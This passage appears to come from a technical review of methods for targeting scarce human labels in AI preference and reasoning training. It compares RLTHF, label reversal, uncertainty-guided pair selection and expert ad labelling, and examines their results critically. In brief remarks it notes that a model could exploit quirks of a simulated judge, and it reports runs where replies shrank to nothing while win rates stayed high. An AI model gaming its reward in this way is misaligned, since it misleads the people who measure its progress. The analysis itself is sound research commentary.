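On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs, or roughly 9,700. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%, or roughly 6,500. The 6% and 7% are shares of the full collections, but all the human labels fell within the working quarter, where they covered about 24% and 28% of the pairs. The final reward models then labelled the full collections, and new reward models trained on those labels reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

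*RLTHF* also reports that the gain per human label was 15.9 times as large with targeting as with random placement on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR. The first ratio is so high partly because random labels achieved almost nothing. If targeting gained 14.9 points, random labels must have gained a little under one.

The "human" labels in these experiments came from the public collections, with no new labelling by people. Before using them, the researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels, found the pairs where its ranking differed from the recorded choice, and reversed those labels. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The researchers then used the altered set of labels as the correct answers in every experiment.

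The researchers made this change because the original annotators' mistakes tend to fall in the same part of the ranking as the difficult pairs, so the method would have spent its budget on wrong labels. They also show that the reversals helped. A model trained by DPO on the altered HH-RLHF labels won 55.7% of comparisons against its starting version, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. On TL;DR, the figures were 60.2% with the altered labels and 59.4% with the original ones.

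Even so, the change probably makes the method look better than it would look with real reviewers. After the reversals, the "human" labels follow patterns that a reward model can learn, because a reward model decided which ones to reverse. A reward model trained on every original label in HH-RLHF still disagreed with a quarter of them, so an accuracy of 89.6% against the original labels would be surprising. The method can recover a cleaned-up version of human judgement from a few thousand labels, but the results don't show how well it would work with tired or inconsistent reviewers.

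To test the final product, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on each set of labels with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model's replies with those from before DPO.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| *RLTHF* | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

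The targeted labels beat the full set of human labels on both collections. *RLTHF* attributes this to leaving noisy pairs out of the reward model's training. With 4,000 test prompts, chance could move each figure by about 1.5 points, so the lead on TL;DR is somewhat uncertain.

### Reversing labels without review

The reversals at the bottom of the ranking take no human time, but they are risky. If the reward model is wrong about a pair, removing the pair loses a correct label, while reversing it replaces that label with a wrong one.

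Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested removing and reversing suspect labels without human review. They trained eight reward models on a preference collection and averaged how far the models scored the recorded choice above the other reply in each pair. They treated the pairs with the lowest averages as mislabelled. After removing or reversing those labels, they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO and had a separate reward model score its replies. Higher scores are better, but scores for different collections are not comparable.

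| Collection | Labels left alone | Doubtful pairs removed | Doubtful labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.001 | 6.333 | 5.248 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 3.889 | 4.114 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 6.482 | 6.125 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 6.534 | 5.207 |

Reversing labels made the scores worse on three of the four collections and barely changed them on the other. Yeh and Li tested treating 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs as doubtful and report the best result, so an unlucky cut-off doesn't explain the losses. *RLTHF* found the opposite on HH-RLHF, where reversing a quarter of the labels raised the win rate, but it used a different model and measure of quality.

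The choice of judge also mattered. Removing pairs that most of six public reward models flagged as mislabelled gave the highest average score on all four collections. A cautious version of *RLTHF* could drop the pairs below the reflection point, or reverse them only when several independent reward models agree. People could also check a sample of the reversals to estimate how many are wrong.

### What each batch of labels added

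*RLTHF* shows how the value of human labels changes as they accumulate. In one experiment, the researchers started with labels from GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, and added five equal batches of human labels. Each batch covered 4% of the working quarter, or about 1,610 pairs on HH-RLHF and 930 on TL;DR.

| Batch | Gain on HH-RLHF (points) | Human labels per point | Gain on TL;DR (points) | Human labels per point |
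|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 330 | 3.4 | 270 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 580 | 2.6 | 360 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 810 | 1.8 | 520 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 560 | 0.8 | 1,160 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 16,100 | 0.4 | 2,330 |

On TL;DR, raising accuracy by one point took almost nine times as many labels in the fifth batch as in the first. The gains on HH-RLHF shrank less regularly, probably partly because of noise. When the researchers ran the same process without human labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF varied between 73.5% and 75.7%. The gains of 2.9 and 0.1 points may therefore reflect two batches that each really added about 1.5 points.

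Later batches have less to correct because the first ones deal with the most common kinds of mistake, leaving rarer ones. Keeping the share of omitted machine labels high throughout this experiment may also have made the last batches less effective. The main experiments lowered that share from the fourth round onwards, as *RLTHF* recommends.

The human labels had almost no effect without repetition and omission. Five batches, or about 8,000 labels, raised accuracy on HH-RLHF by 0.8 points, from 75.0% to 75.8%. The version with no human labels gained 0.7 points, and the version with human labels and both techniques gained 12.7. On TL;DR, the corresponding gains were 1.3, 0.5 and 9.0 points. Even when the right pairs are chosen, human corrections can have little effect if the machine labels outweigh them in training.

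This result also changes how to interpret the comparison with random choice. The random version mixed human labels into GPT-4o's labels, apparently without repeating the human labels or leaving out doubtful machine labels. It gained a little under one point on HH-RLHF, about the same as targeted labels gained without those techniques. The two experiments started from different machine labels, so the match is only approximate. But it suggests that the ratio of 15.9 measures the whole procedure, and that targeting alone might have achieved far less. *RLTHF* does not report a fairer test, which would choose at random which examples people label, then repeat those labels and omit doubtful machine labels in the same way.

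By the fourth round, accuracy was up to 4.2 points higher when people labelled pairs in batches than when they labelled the same number all at once, because each new reward model produced a new ranking with different doubtful pairs. Splitting the pairs into smaller batches brought no clear further benefit. Since every round requires retraining and another wait for reviewers, *RLTHF* recommends about two batches.

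### Using one correction to find similar pairs

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, annotators verified a set of pairs, using search engines for factual claims and running code to see whether it worked. The researchers then tested the current reward model on these pairs and gave the human judgements more influence by searching a large unverified pool for similar pairs.

The number of similar pairs the program retrieves depends on p, the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotators' choice. If p is 0.5 or lower, the program retrieves eight. Otherwise, it retrieves 8(1 − p), rounded up. For example, it retrieves four for a verified pair with p = 0.6 and one for a verified pair with p = 0.95.

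Several language models then label the retrieved pairs, with related human labels in the prompt as examples. The reward model trains on the machine labels, while the human labels are mainly for testing it and guiding the labelling. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

Eight different pairs probably teach a reward model more than eight copies of the same one. However, the language models may apply a human verdict to pairs where it doesn't hold, and training then spreads that mistake. The approach has an advantage when the reward model is confidently wrong, because the program checks the model's predictions against human verdicts and adds all eight similar pairs when it finds such a mistake, rather than treating the prediction as reliable. This only works if annotators have already verified a pair of that kind.

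### Google's reviews of unsafe advertisements

Krause and Chang (2025) describe a related process from Google Ads in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. The task is to decide whether an advertisement breaks a policy, for example by being clickbait. Fewer than 1% of ads in normal traffic are clickbait, so reviewers who picked ads at random would mostly see harmless ones.

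A language model first labels a large number of ads using a description of the policy. A program then groups the ads by similarity, with separate groups for those labelled clickbait and those labelled harmless. Where a clickbait group overlaps with a harmless group, the model is probably confusing the two. In each overlap, the program finds pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to experts, since at least one label in each pair may well be wrong. If there are too many pairs for the budget, the program prioritises those that cover more of the range of ads.

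The experts' labels are then split at random. One part is used to fine-tune the model, and the other to measure how well the model agrees with the experts and how well the experts agree with each other. The cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as much as they agree among themselves, or until it stops improving. This rule avoids paying for more labels to settle cases that the experts can't agree on.

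The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If 5% of ads are clickbait, a model that labels everything harmless agrees with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time. But chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is zero. Plain accuracy would make this useless model look excellent.

Krause and Chang tested two small Gemini models on an easier and a harder policy. They trained each model on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, then compared it with a version trained on the experts' labels. The expert versions used roughly 400 training examples for the easier policy and 250 for the harder one.

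| Agreement with experts (kappa) | Easier policy | Harder policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |

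The larger model improved by 55–65% with far less data, while the smaller one gained almost nothing. The smaller model may lack the capacity to draw such fine distinctions, in which case better labels can't help. Even the larger model stopped improving slightly below the crowd workers and well below the level at which experts agree with each other.

The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, for which Krause and Chang report reductions of up to four orders of magnitude but no detailed results. The experiments described here used about 250 to 400 times fewer training examples. They also needed another 250 or so examples for the easier policy and 150 for the harder one to measure progress, and pairs of experts rated the examples.

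The experiments changed several things at once. The expert labels were more accurate than the crowd labels, focused on confusing cases, and were positive about 40% of the time, compared with about 5% for the crowd labels. Krause and Chang don't report a version in which experts labelled randomly chosen ads, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the selection. If 1% of ads are clickbait, 400 random ads would contain only about four examples, so much of the benefit may come from simply finding enough clickbait. The evaluation also used ads that the process had selected, so performance on ordinary traffic could differ.

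The results also depend on label quality. In Google's experience, a small expert set reliably beats crowd labels only if the experts' kappa is above 0.8. The harder policy improved with a kappa of 0.78, so this is a rule of thumb. But each wrong label makes up a much larger share of 250 training examples than of 100,000.

### Mistakes that the ranking hides

These methods need an initial labeller that is roughly right, and they work best on mistakes that don't form a consistent pattern. Suppose the shorter reply is better in all 1,000 pairs, but the machine picks the longer one in 950 of them. The reward model learns to favour length. The 950 wrong labels then rank near the top for reliability and the 50 correct ones near the bottom, where a program may reverse them. Every label would then be wrong, and reviewers might never see the problem.

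*RLTHF* guards against this by having people check a small sample from the top of the ranking, less than 0.1% of the data, before relying on it. If they often disagree with the machine's labels, the researchers rewrite its instructions. This would catch a labeller that got the whole task wrong, but such a small sample could easily miss a narrower mistake.

A weaker labeller is less of a problem than a consistently biased one. GPT-4o mini started 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 points behind on TL;DR. After people had labelled 10% of the pairs, it was only 0.4 points behind on HH-RLHF and was 0.2 points ahead on TL;DR. But both models come from the same company and may share biases that wouldn't show up in this comparison.

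Google's process has a similar limitation. It finds a mislabelled ad only if an ad like it has the opposite label. If the first model labels every example of a new kind of clickbait as harmless, the process may find no overlap and send none of them to an expert.

The approach seems better suited to preferences and policies than to isolated facts. A reward model can detect that a label conflicts with a pattern because many pairs share that pattern, but a wrong birthday for one mathematician doesn't conflict with anyone else's birthday. A second model trained on a large set of machine-written answers would therefore have little basis for ranking that birthday as doubtful.

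A random audit of the labels ranked as reliable could still reveal a mistake the machine makes consistently. The correction would need extra weight in training, because thousands of machine labels would still contain the mistake.

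## Choosing questions by the model's uncertainty: gains and a null result

A person who corrects machine labels works on replies that already exist. A model in training can also write new replies, and the training software can send people the pairs from which the model would learn most. Two studies from 2026 tested this on preferences and got conflicting results. One matched ordinary training with a tenth as many labels, while the other found no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random. The studies used different baselines, rules for choosing pairs and ways of learning from each label, which may explain much of the conflict.

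### Asking about the most disputed pair

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices between replies. Their method handles prompts in batches of 64:

1. The language model writes sixteen replies to each prompt, with some randomness.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs, a reward model predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first reply. It makes 100 such predictions, using 100 different heads.
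3. The program requests a choice for the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.
4. The choices update the reward model and its heads, and the reward model's scores then update the language model.

A head is a small network that turns the reward model's activations into a score. Each of the 100 has a part with random weights that never change and a part that learns. The fixed part helps to stop the heads from all settling on the same prediction. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the model's parameters. With P_z for the prediction of head z, the rule picks the replies A and B that maximise

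Var_z [P_z(a person prefers A to B)].

One prompt asked whether a remark about the water in fruit and vegetables was positive or negative. The pair of replies with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The first pair differs only in wording, so only the second lets a person choose between different answers. These examples come from the start of training, before the heads had learned from any choices. The variance then mostly reflects how different the two replies look to a set of random networks, so some of the early benefit may come from variety alone.

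The rule can only choose among replies that the model writes. If all sixteen name Sydney as Australia's capital, no pair includes the correct answer, and a person can only pick the better-worded wrong one.

### How much of the gain comes from choosing the pair

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method reached the same win rate as offline training on 200,000. A simulator made these choices instead of people, using a reward model that Asghari and colleagues had built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. For each pair of responses, the simulator converted their two scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, then used that probability to draw a choice at random.

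The same simulator measured success by win rate, the average probability over 1,000 new prompts that it chooses the trained model's reply over the one from before preference training. A model that learned to exploit a quirk of the simulator would therefore appear to improve. The simulated choices also follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, whereas real annotators may have no settled preference.

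The experiment compared four methods.

| Method | When the language model updates | Pair sent for a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all the choices are in | Two random replies from the starting model |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 choices | Two random replies from the latest model |
| Online | After every 64 choices | Two of sixteen replies, at random |
| Uncertainty-guided | After every 64 choices | The most disputed pair among sixteen replies |

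The tenfold gain compares the last method with the first, so it combines the effects of frequent updates and better questions. The online method with random pairs is the control that separates these effects. Its head is simpler than the last method's, but Asghari and colleagues found that the more complex head didn't help the other methods, so the main remaining difference is how the pairs are chosen.

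In the curves of win rate against the number of choices, uncertainty-guided choice is highest, offline training is lowest, and the other two methods lie in between. Frequent updates therefore account for part of the gain, and the choice of pair adds to it. We can learn little from the periodic method at 20,000 choices, because its first update comes only after 25,600.

The gains from frequent updates and from choosing pairs by uncertainty multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that online training with random pairs needed 60,000 choices to reach the same win rate. Frequent updates would then have cut the number of choices needed from 200,000 to 60,000, a factor of 3.3, and choosing the pairs would have cut it from 60,000 to 20,000, a factor of 3. Asghari and colleagues conclude that both contributions are very large, but they give a multiple only for the two together, so uncertainty-guided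 choice shouldn't be credited with the whole tenfold gain.

Frequent updates also required a change to the training rule. Training changes the probability of a reply in proportion to P − 0.5, where P is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the reply beats the other one. If P is 0.7 for one reply, that reply gets a push of +0.2 and the other gets −0.2. With this rule alone, the win rate eventually collapsed. Adding a small positive number to every push prevented the collapse. With an added 0.01, for example, the pushes would be +0.21 and −0.19. Slowing down learning or returning to an earlier version of the model also prevented the collapse, but both gave worse results.

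### The thousandfold forecast

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would match a billion offline choices with only a million, a gain of 1,000 times. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of both methods, where n is the number of choices and each method has its own a and b. They then extended the two curves. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, with one choice for each, so the offline curve would have to hold for 5,000 times as many choices.

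Small changes in the fitted exponents make a big difference to the forecast when going from 20,000 choices to a million, a factor of 50. Under this formula, if the number of guided choices grows by a factor of k, the number of offline choices needed to match them grows by a factor of k^ρ, where ρ is the guided method's b divided by the offline method's b. Starting from a tenfold gain, a ρ of about 2.2 produces the thousandfold forecast, but a ρ of 1.5 would produce only about a 70-fold gain.

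The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps rising towards 100%, but in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, every curve appeared to level off.

### An earlier version with a fixed language model

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, by Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), isolates the effect of pair selection more cleanly. The language model, Gemini Nano, stayed fixed, and only the reward model learned. Every method updated its reward model after each batch of 32 simulated choices, so frequent updates gave none of them an advantage. The best method needed only about a tenth as many choices to match the level that random selection reached after 30,000.

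The best method was double Thompson sampling. It picks one of ten heads at random and takes that head's highest-scoring reply. It repeats this with other randomly picked heads until it has two different replies, so both have some chance of being the best. The rule that picks the most disputed pair did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it uses labels on replies that earlier choices have shown to be poor. Zhao and Jun raise a similar objection to measuring every score precisely when only the winner matters.

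Asghari and colleagues nevertheless use the most disputed pair and don't compare this choice with double Thompson sampling. The rule may do less harm in their method because the language model learns too, so poor replies should gradually disappear from the sixteen candidates.

The 2024 test was also unusually hard for random choice. Each reward model had to find the best of 100 replies to a new prompt, but a random training pair included any given one of the 100 candidates only one time in fifty. A method that concentrates on likely winners can gain much more in such a test than in one where ordinary replies are good enough.

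### When random choice did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active choice on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. It used an online form of DPO, in which the model writes replies, a judge chooses between two of them, and the choice is used to update the model directly. The judges were three reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5. No people labelled the replies here either. The judge that supplied the training labels also measured the trained model's win rate against the model from before DPO.

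Random choice did better in all six comparisons with GPT-5-family judges. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Task and model | Judge | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, active choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
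| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Random choice had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. Active choice led by more than three percentage points in only five, and in each of those the model's general abilities had dropped sharply on average under random choice.

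Active choice didn't save human labels, and it was also slower. Each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, about 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random choice. The extra time is the weaker objection, because at an assumed price of $3 an hour for the processor, the additional 172 seconds cost about 14 cents, which is near the low end of Skywork's estimate for one preference label.

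Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models need little steering and that their replies vary enough for random pairs to be informative. That is plausible, but their selection rule could also explain the null result. The rule first picks the prompts where the model's replies have the highest entropy, and among those it picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, the score that DPO derives from the language model's own probabilities. A large difference means that the model already strongly favours one reply, so the second step selects comparisons whose result the model can predict.

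Three invented pairs show how much this rule differs from other rules. Each row lists the probabilities that four heads give to the first reply. For simplicity, their average is also used as DPO's own estimate.

| Pair | Predictions of four heads | Average | Variance | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | Largest reward difference |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Closest to a tie |
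| 3 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.08 | Most disputed |

The model learns a lot from a label on pair 1 if the judge disagrees with it, because the label corrects a confident mistake. But if the estimate of 0.95 is accurate, the judge disagrees only one time in twenty.

The first step also has a problem, because its entropy estimate depends on reply length. It averages −log π(y | x) over the model's replies, where π(y | x) is the probability of the whole reply y to prompt x. Longer replies have lower probabilities, so a request for an essay could rank above a factual question on which the model is split between two one-word answers.

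The null result is good evidence against this particular rule in online DPO. It is much weaker evidence about choosing the pair closest to a tie or the pair on which an ensemble disagrees, because Oh and colleagues tested neither.

### Runs that damaged the model

Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, where active choice sometimes helped. When they trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with the safety reward model Beaver as the judge, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs but hardly changed with active choice. With DeBERTa, the weakest judge, the average loss was 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 with active choice.

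The runs behind these averages differed widely. In the test with Beaver, the standard deviation over three random runs was 15.9 points. One run that lost about 28 points and two that lost almost nothing would produce these figures. Choosing questions at random seems to have caused a large loss in an occasional run rather than a similar loss in every run.

Win rates can fail to reveal such a collapse. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver as the judge, the average reply shrank from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all sixteen sampled replies were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%.

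Active choice did not reliably prevent these failures. On the instruction-following task, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average under both methods when Skywork's reward model was the judge. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under active choice and gained 1.1 under random choice. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random choice and in three with active choice, but with only three runs in each, that difference could be luck. Under the GPT-5-family judges, neither method lowered average accuracy by more than about 0.1 points, so a better judge may do more to prevent these failures than a better choice of pairs.

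### Buying answers to reasoning problems

Choosing what to label produced clearer gains in a study of problems with checkable answers. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained models on about 17,400 mathematics problems. For each problem, the model writes eight solutions, and training makes solutions with the right final answer more likely. If nobody has supplied the answer, training can treat the most common of the model's eight answers as correct.

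This works for a while, but a wrong majority answer makes the model more likely to repeat it, so later majorities are wrong more often and accuracy eventually collapses. When Wang and colleagues left out the problems with a wrong majority, training remained stable. The next step is to decide which problems justify paying for the true answer.

Their selection score measures how much the true answer would change what the model learns. Each solution gets a reward r of 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Training then computes an advantage,

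A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r,

where a positive value makes a solution more likely and a negative value makes it less likely. The score, called the corrective advantage gap, compares the advantages A under the true answer with the advantages à under the majority answer:

gap = √[Σ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²].

In one of their examples, two of eight solutions give the answer 3, which wins the vote. The true answer is 6, which only one solution gives. Scoring by the vote gives each of the two solutions that answered 3 an advantage of 1.73 and the correct solution −0.58. Scoring by the true answer gives the correct solution 2.65 and all the others −0.38. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of advantages is 4.41.

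| The model's eight answers | Gap |
|---|---|
| Seven agree on a wrong answer and one is right | 5.66 |
| Two agree on a wrong answer, which wins the vote, and one is right | 4.41 |
| Five agree on a wrong answer and none is right | 2.83 |
| All eight agree on a wrong answer | 0 |
| The majority is right | 0 |

The score is highest for some errors that a model makes with high confidence, as long as at least one solution is right. An ordinary uncertainty measure would rank these errors low, because seven matching answers out of eight look reliable. But an error that appears in all eight solutions scores zero. In this type of training, the model learns only from differences between solutions, so even providing the true answer would have no effect. Fixing such an error requires another method, such as fine-tuning the model on the correct answer.

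Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues predict the gap with two small networks, which use the model's activations, the lengths of its solutions and the spread of its answers. The first network estimates whether the majority answer is right. The program trains the model on the majority answers rated most likely to be right, which cover 10% or 25% of the problems, depending on the model. For the other problems, the second network predicts how many of the minority solutions are right, which is enough to estimate the gap. The program requests the true answers to the problems with the largest predicted gaps, up to 20% of all the problems, and leaves the remaining ones out of training. Both networks learn from the true answers collected along the way.

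The correct answers came from an existing public collection, so nobody had to work them out during the experiment. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true answers, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true answers, chosen by entropy | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
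| 20% true answers, chosen by the actual gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% true answers, full method | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

The full method closed 55% to 88% of the gap between majority answers and complete labels. Choosing the problems with the highest entropy, where the model's answers were most spread out, did about as well as choosing at random. On separate logic puzzles, entropy did much better than random choice for the 8-billion-parameter model (29.8% against 10.5%) but much worse for the 4-billion-parameter model (12.8% against 29.6%).

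However, the comparison also favours the full method because all the other methods that obtained true answers for 20% of the problems trained on the majority answer for every remaining problem, even when it was wrong. That would explain why true answers for a random fifth of the problems added almost nothing. *RLTHF* reports a similar result, in which a few thousand human labels had little effect when mixed with many more machine labels.

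The method in the fourth row uses the actual gap, which no real selection method could know in advance, yet it did worse than the full method, which uses predicted gaps. Leaving out doubtful problems must therefore account for some of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues dropped the majority answers from the other methods and trained only on the true answers they had obtained, those methods improved too, and the full method then beat most of them on mathematics.

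Choosing the right problems still seems to help. Results were worse when the program obtained answers for a random selection of the problems that the first network had marked as unreliable than when it used the second network's predictions to choose. The extra computing made total training time about 8% longer than with random selection. The smallest model did as well when trained on 40% of the answers as when trained on all of them.

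### Why the results differ

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main baseline | Offline training | Online DPO with random pairs | Majority answers, with and without random labels |
| Source of labels | Simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Reward models and GPT-5-family judges | Answers from a public collection |
| Room for improvement | Apparently large, since the win rate kept rising with more choices | Very little in some cases, unclear in others | 3.5 to 9.1 points on mathematics |
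| Measure of success | Win rate according to the simulator | Win rate according to the judge, and benchmark accuracy | Share of correct answers |

The two preference studies conflict less when measured against the same baseline. Oh and colleagues compare active choice with online training on random pairs, which corresponds to the third of the four methods in the DeepMind study. Their result therefore conflicts only with the gap between the third and fourth methods, which is smaller than the headline gain. Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier work on active choice achieved gains of two to five times.

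The remaining conflict may come partly from how each method uses a label. In DPO, a label directly affects only the two replies in the pair, though the change may spread through the model's weights. In DeepMind's method, each label improves a reward model that then scores sixteen replies to every new prompt, so an informative label can shape many later updates. When Asghari and colleagues tried online training without a reward model, it did somewhat better than offline training but wasn't competitive with their main online method. They don't report whether choosing pairs by uncertainty would have helped there.

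Active choice also can't add much when random choice already gets close to the best possible result. Training on random pairs gave Qwen3-1.7B a 97.9% win rate on harmlessness with DeBERTa as the judge, leaving about two points to gain. The win rates of 53% to 58% for Qwen2.5-7B are harder to interpret, because the model may have had little left to learn or may have learned slowly under both methods. Wang and colleagues can distinguish these explanations because they also trained on all the true answers, which shows how much there was to gain. Neither preference study includes a comparable upper limit.

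Their labels also contain more information, because a true answer marks all eight solutions as right or wrong, while a preference label only ranks two replies. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration*, a 2025 conference paper, argues that with earlier online methods, active or not, the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially with the range of the reward scores. It names questions with objectively correct answers as a case where this matters, because people choose so one-sidedly between the replies. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raising the better reply's lead in score from 3 to 6 makes a choice about 18 times less informative about the scores. The paper proposes a method that reduces this growth, but where a reviewer can supply the correct answer, asking for it directly is probably a better use of the label.

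## Getting a reliable judgement on difficult items

Asking for the correct answer only helps if the reviewer knows it. Selection methods pick items on which the model is fragile or uncertain, and many of these are probably hard for people too, because they are obscure, ambiguous or close to a tie. Suppose reviewers label 95% of ordinary items correctly but only 75% of fragile ones. Choosing a hundred fragile items instead of a hundred ordinary ones would then raise the number of wrong labels from 5 to 25, and the errors would fall on the items where labels matter most.

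Second opinions help less on fragile items. If three reviewers err independently, their majority vote is wrong on fewer than 1 in 100 ordinary items but on about 16 in 100 fragile ones. A fragile item would need nine such reviewers to match the accuracy of one reviewer on an ordinary item. Real reviewers share misconceptions, so even nine may not be enough.

A team that tests its reviewers on ordinary items will overestimate their accuracy on difficult ones. If the model is right on 80% of fragile answers, reviewers with 75% accuracy who overwrite all of them lose a net 5 correct answers per hundred. Using the reviewers' 95% accuracy on ordinary items, the team would have predicted a gain of 15. The reviewer accuracy in the value formula must therefore be measured on items like those under review.

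### Do people falter where models do?

The closest evidence comes from an experiment that varied the instructions instead of the items. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) asked people and five open models to rate how offensive a text was or to classify its emotion. For each task, they wrote a basic instruction and tested nine altered versions on people. Ten people labelled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. The models answered 100 times per text and version. The table shows which alterations significantly changed people's answers.

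| Change to the instruction | Offensiveness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Different labels or a different scale | Yes (two versions) | Yes |
| Labels in another order | Yes (reversed) | No (shuffled) |
| Typing errors in the labels | No | Yes |
| Added definitions | Yes | No |
| Request for a confidence score | Yes | No |
| Plea to be careful | No | Yes |
| Labels in capitals | No | No |
| A different conjunction in the list of labels | No | No |
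| Request for an explanation | Not tested | No |

People's answers changed under eight of the 18 altered instructions, whereas chance alone would produce about one such change. Most of these eight were also among the alterations that changed the models' answers most. The exception was the plea to be careful, which affected people much more than models. Some of the effect of new labels is unavoidable, since a seven-point scale offers answers that a five-label scale doesn't.

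The models were still more brittle than people in one respect. The distance between their answers and those under the basic instruction varied much more from one change to another (a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.03 for people).

The experiment shows that changing the form can change the labels. If reviewers switch from five labels to a seven-point scale halfway through a project, the team can't simply pool the results. Neither task has a single correct answer, so a shift in the answers isn't necessarily an error. The experiment also doesn't show whether people make mistakes on the same facts that a model stops getting right under pressure.

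Survey researchers test the wording of their questions before using them, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the same for instructions to models. In its test, restructuring the clauses of an instruction shifted the models' annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings with the same meaning.

### Breaking long replies into claims

To compare two long replies, a reviewer has to read both, remember what each contains and work out where they differ. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that does part of this work. GPT-4 splits each reply into claims that each contain one piece of information. Another model scores how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. Lines connect similar claims in the two replies, and the reviewer can still read the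 full text.

In the main test, 160 people recruited online made five comparisons with the DxHF interface and five with plain text. Their choices matched the reference choice from HH-RLHF 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with plain text. The gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers left out participants who were fully certain of their answers. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF.

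Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Plain text was 11.6 points better than that and DxHF was 16.3 points better, a gain of 4.7 points. The number of independent votes needed to settle a comparison falls roughly with the square of the lead over guessing, and (16.3/11.6)² is about 2, so one DxHF label would be worth about two ordinary ones. Each DxHF label takes 18 seconds longer, so DxHF would save time overall whenever an ordinary comparison takes more than 18 seconds. This is likely for the replies in the test, which had at least five sentences each. The true gain could be much smaller, though, because the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.03).

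The reference choices are also noisy. *RLTHF* reversed a quarter of the labels in the same collection before treating them as correct, so 66.3% measures agreement with earlier annotators more than accuracy. Shi and colleagues removed questions that need specialist knowledge, such as how a rock turns into a crystal, so their result supports using the interface for replies that are long and hard to compare, but not for facts the reviewer doesn't know. They also consider the interface a poor fit for judging tone or coherence, and one participant warned that it tempts people to skip the full text.

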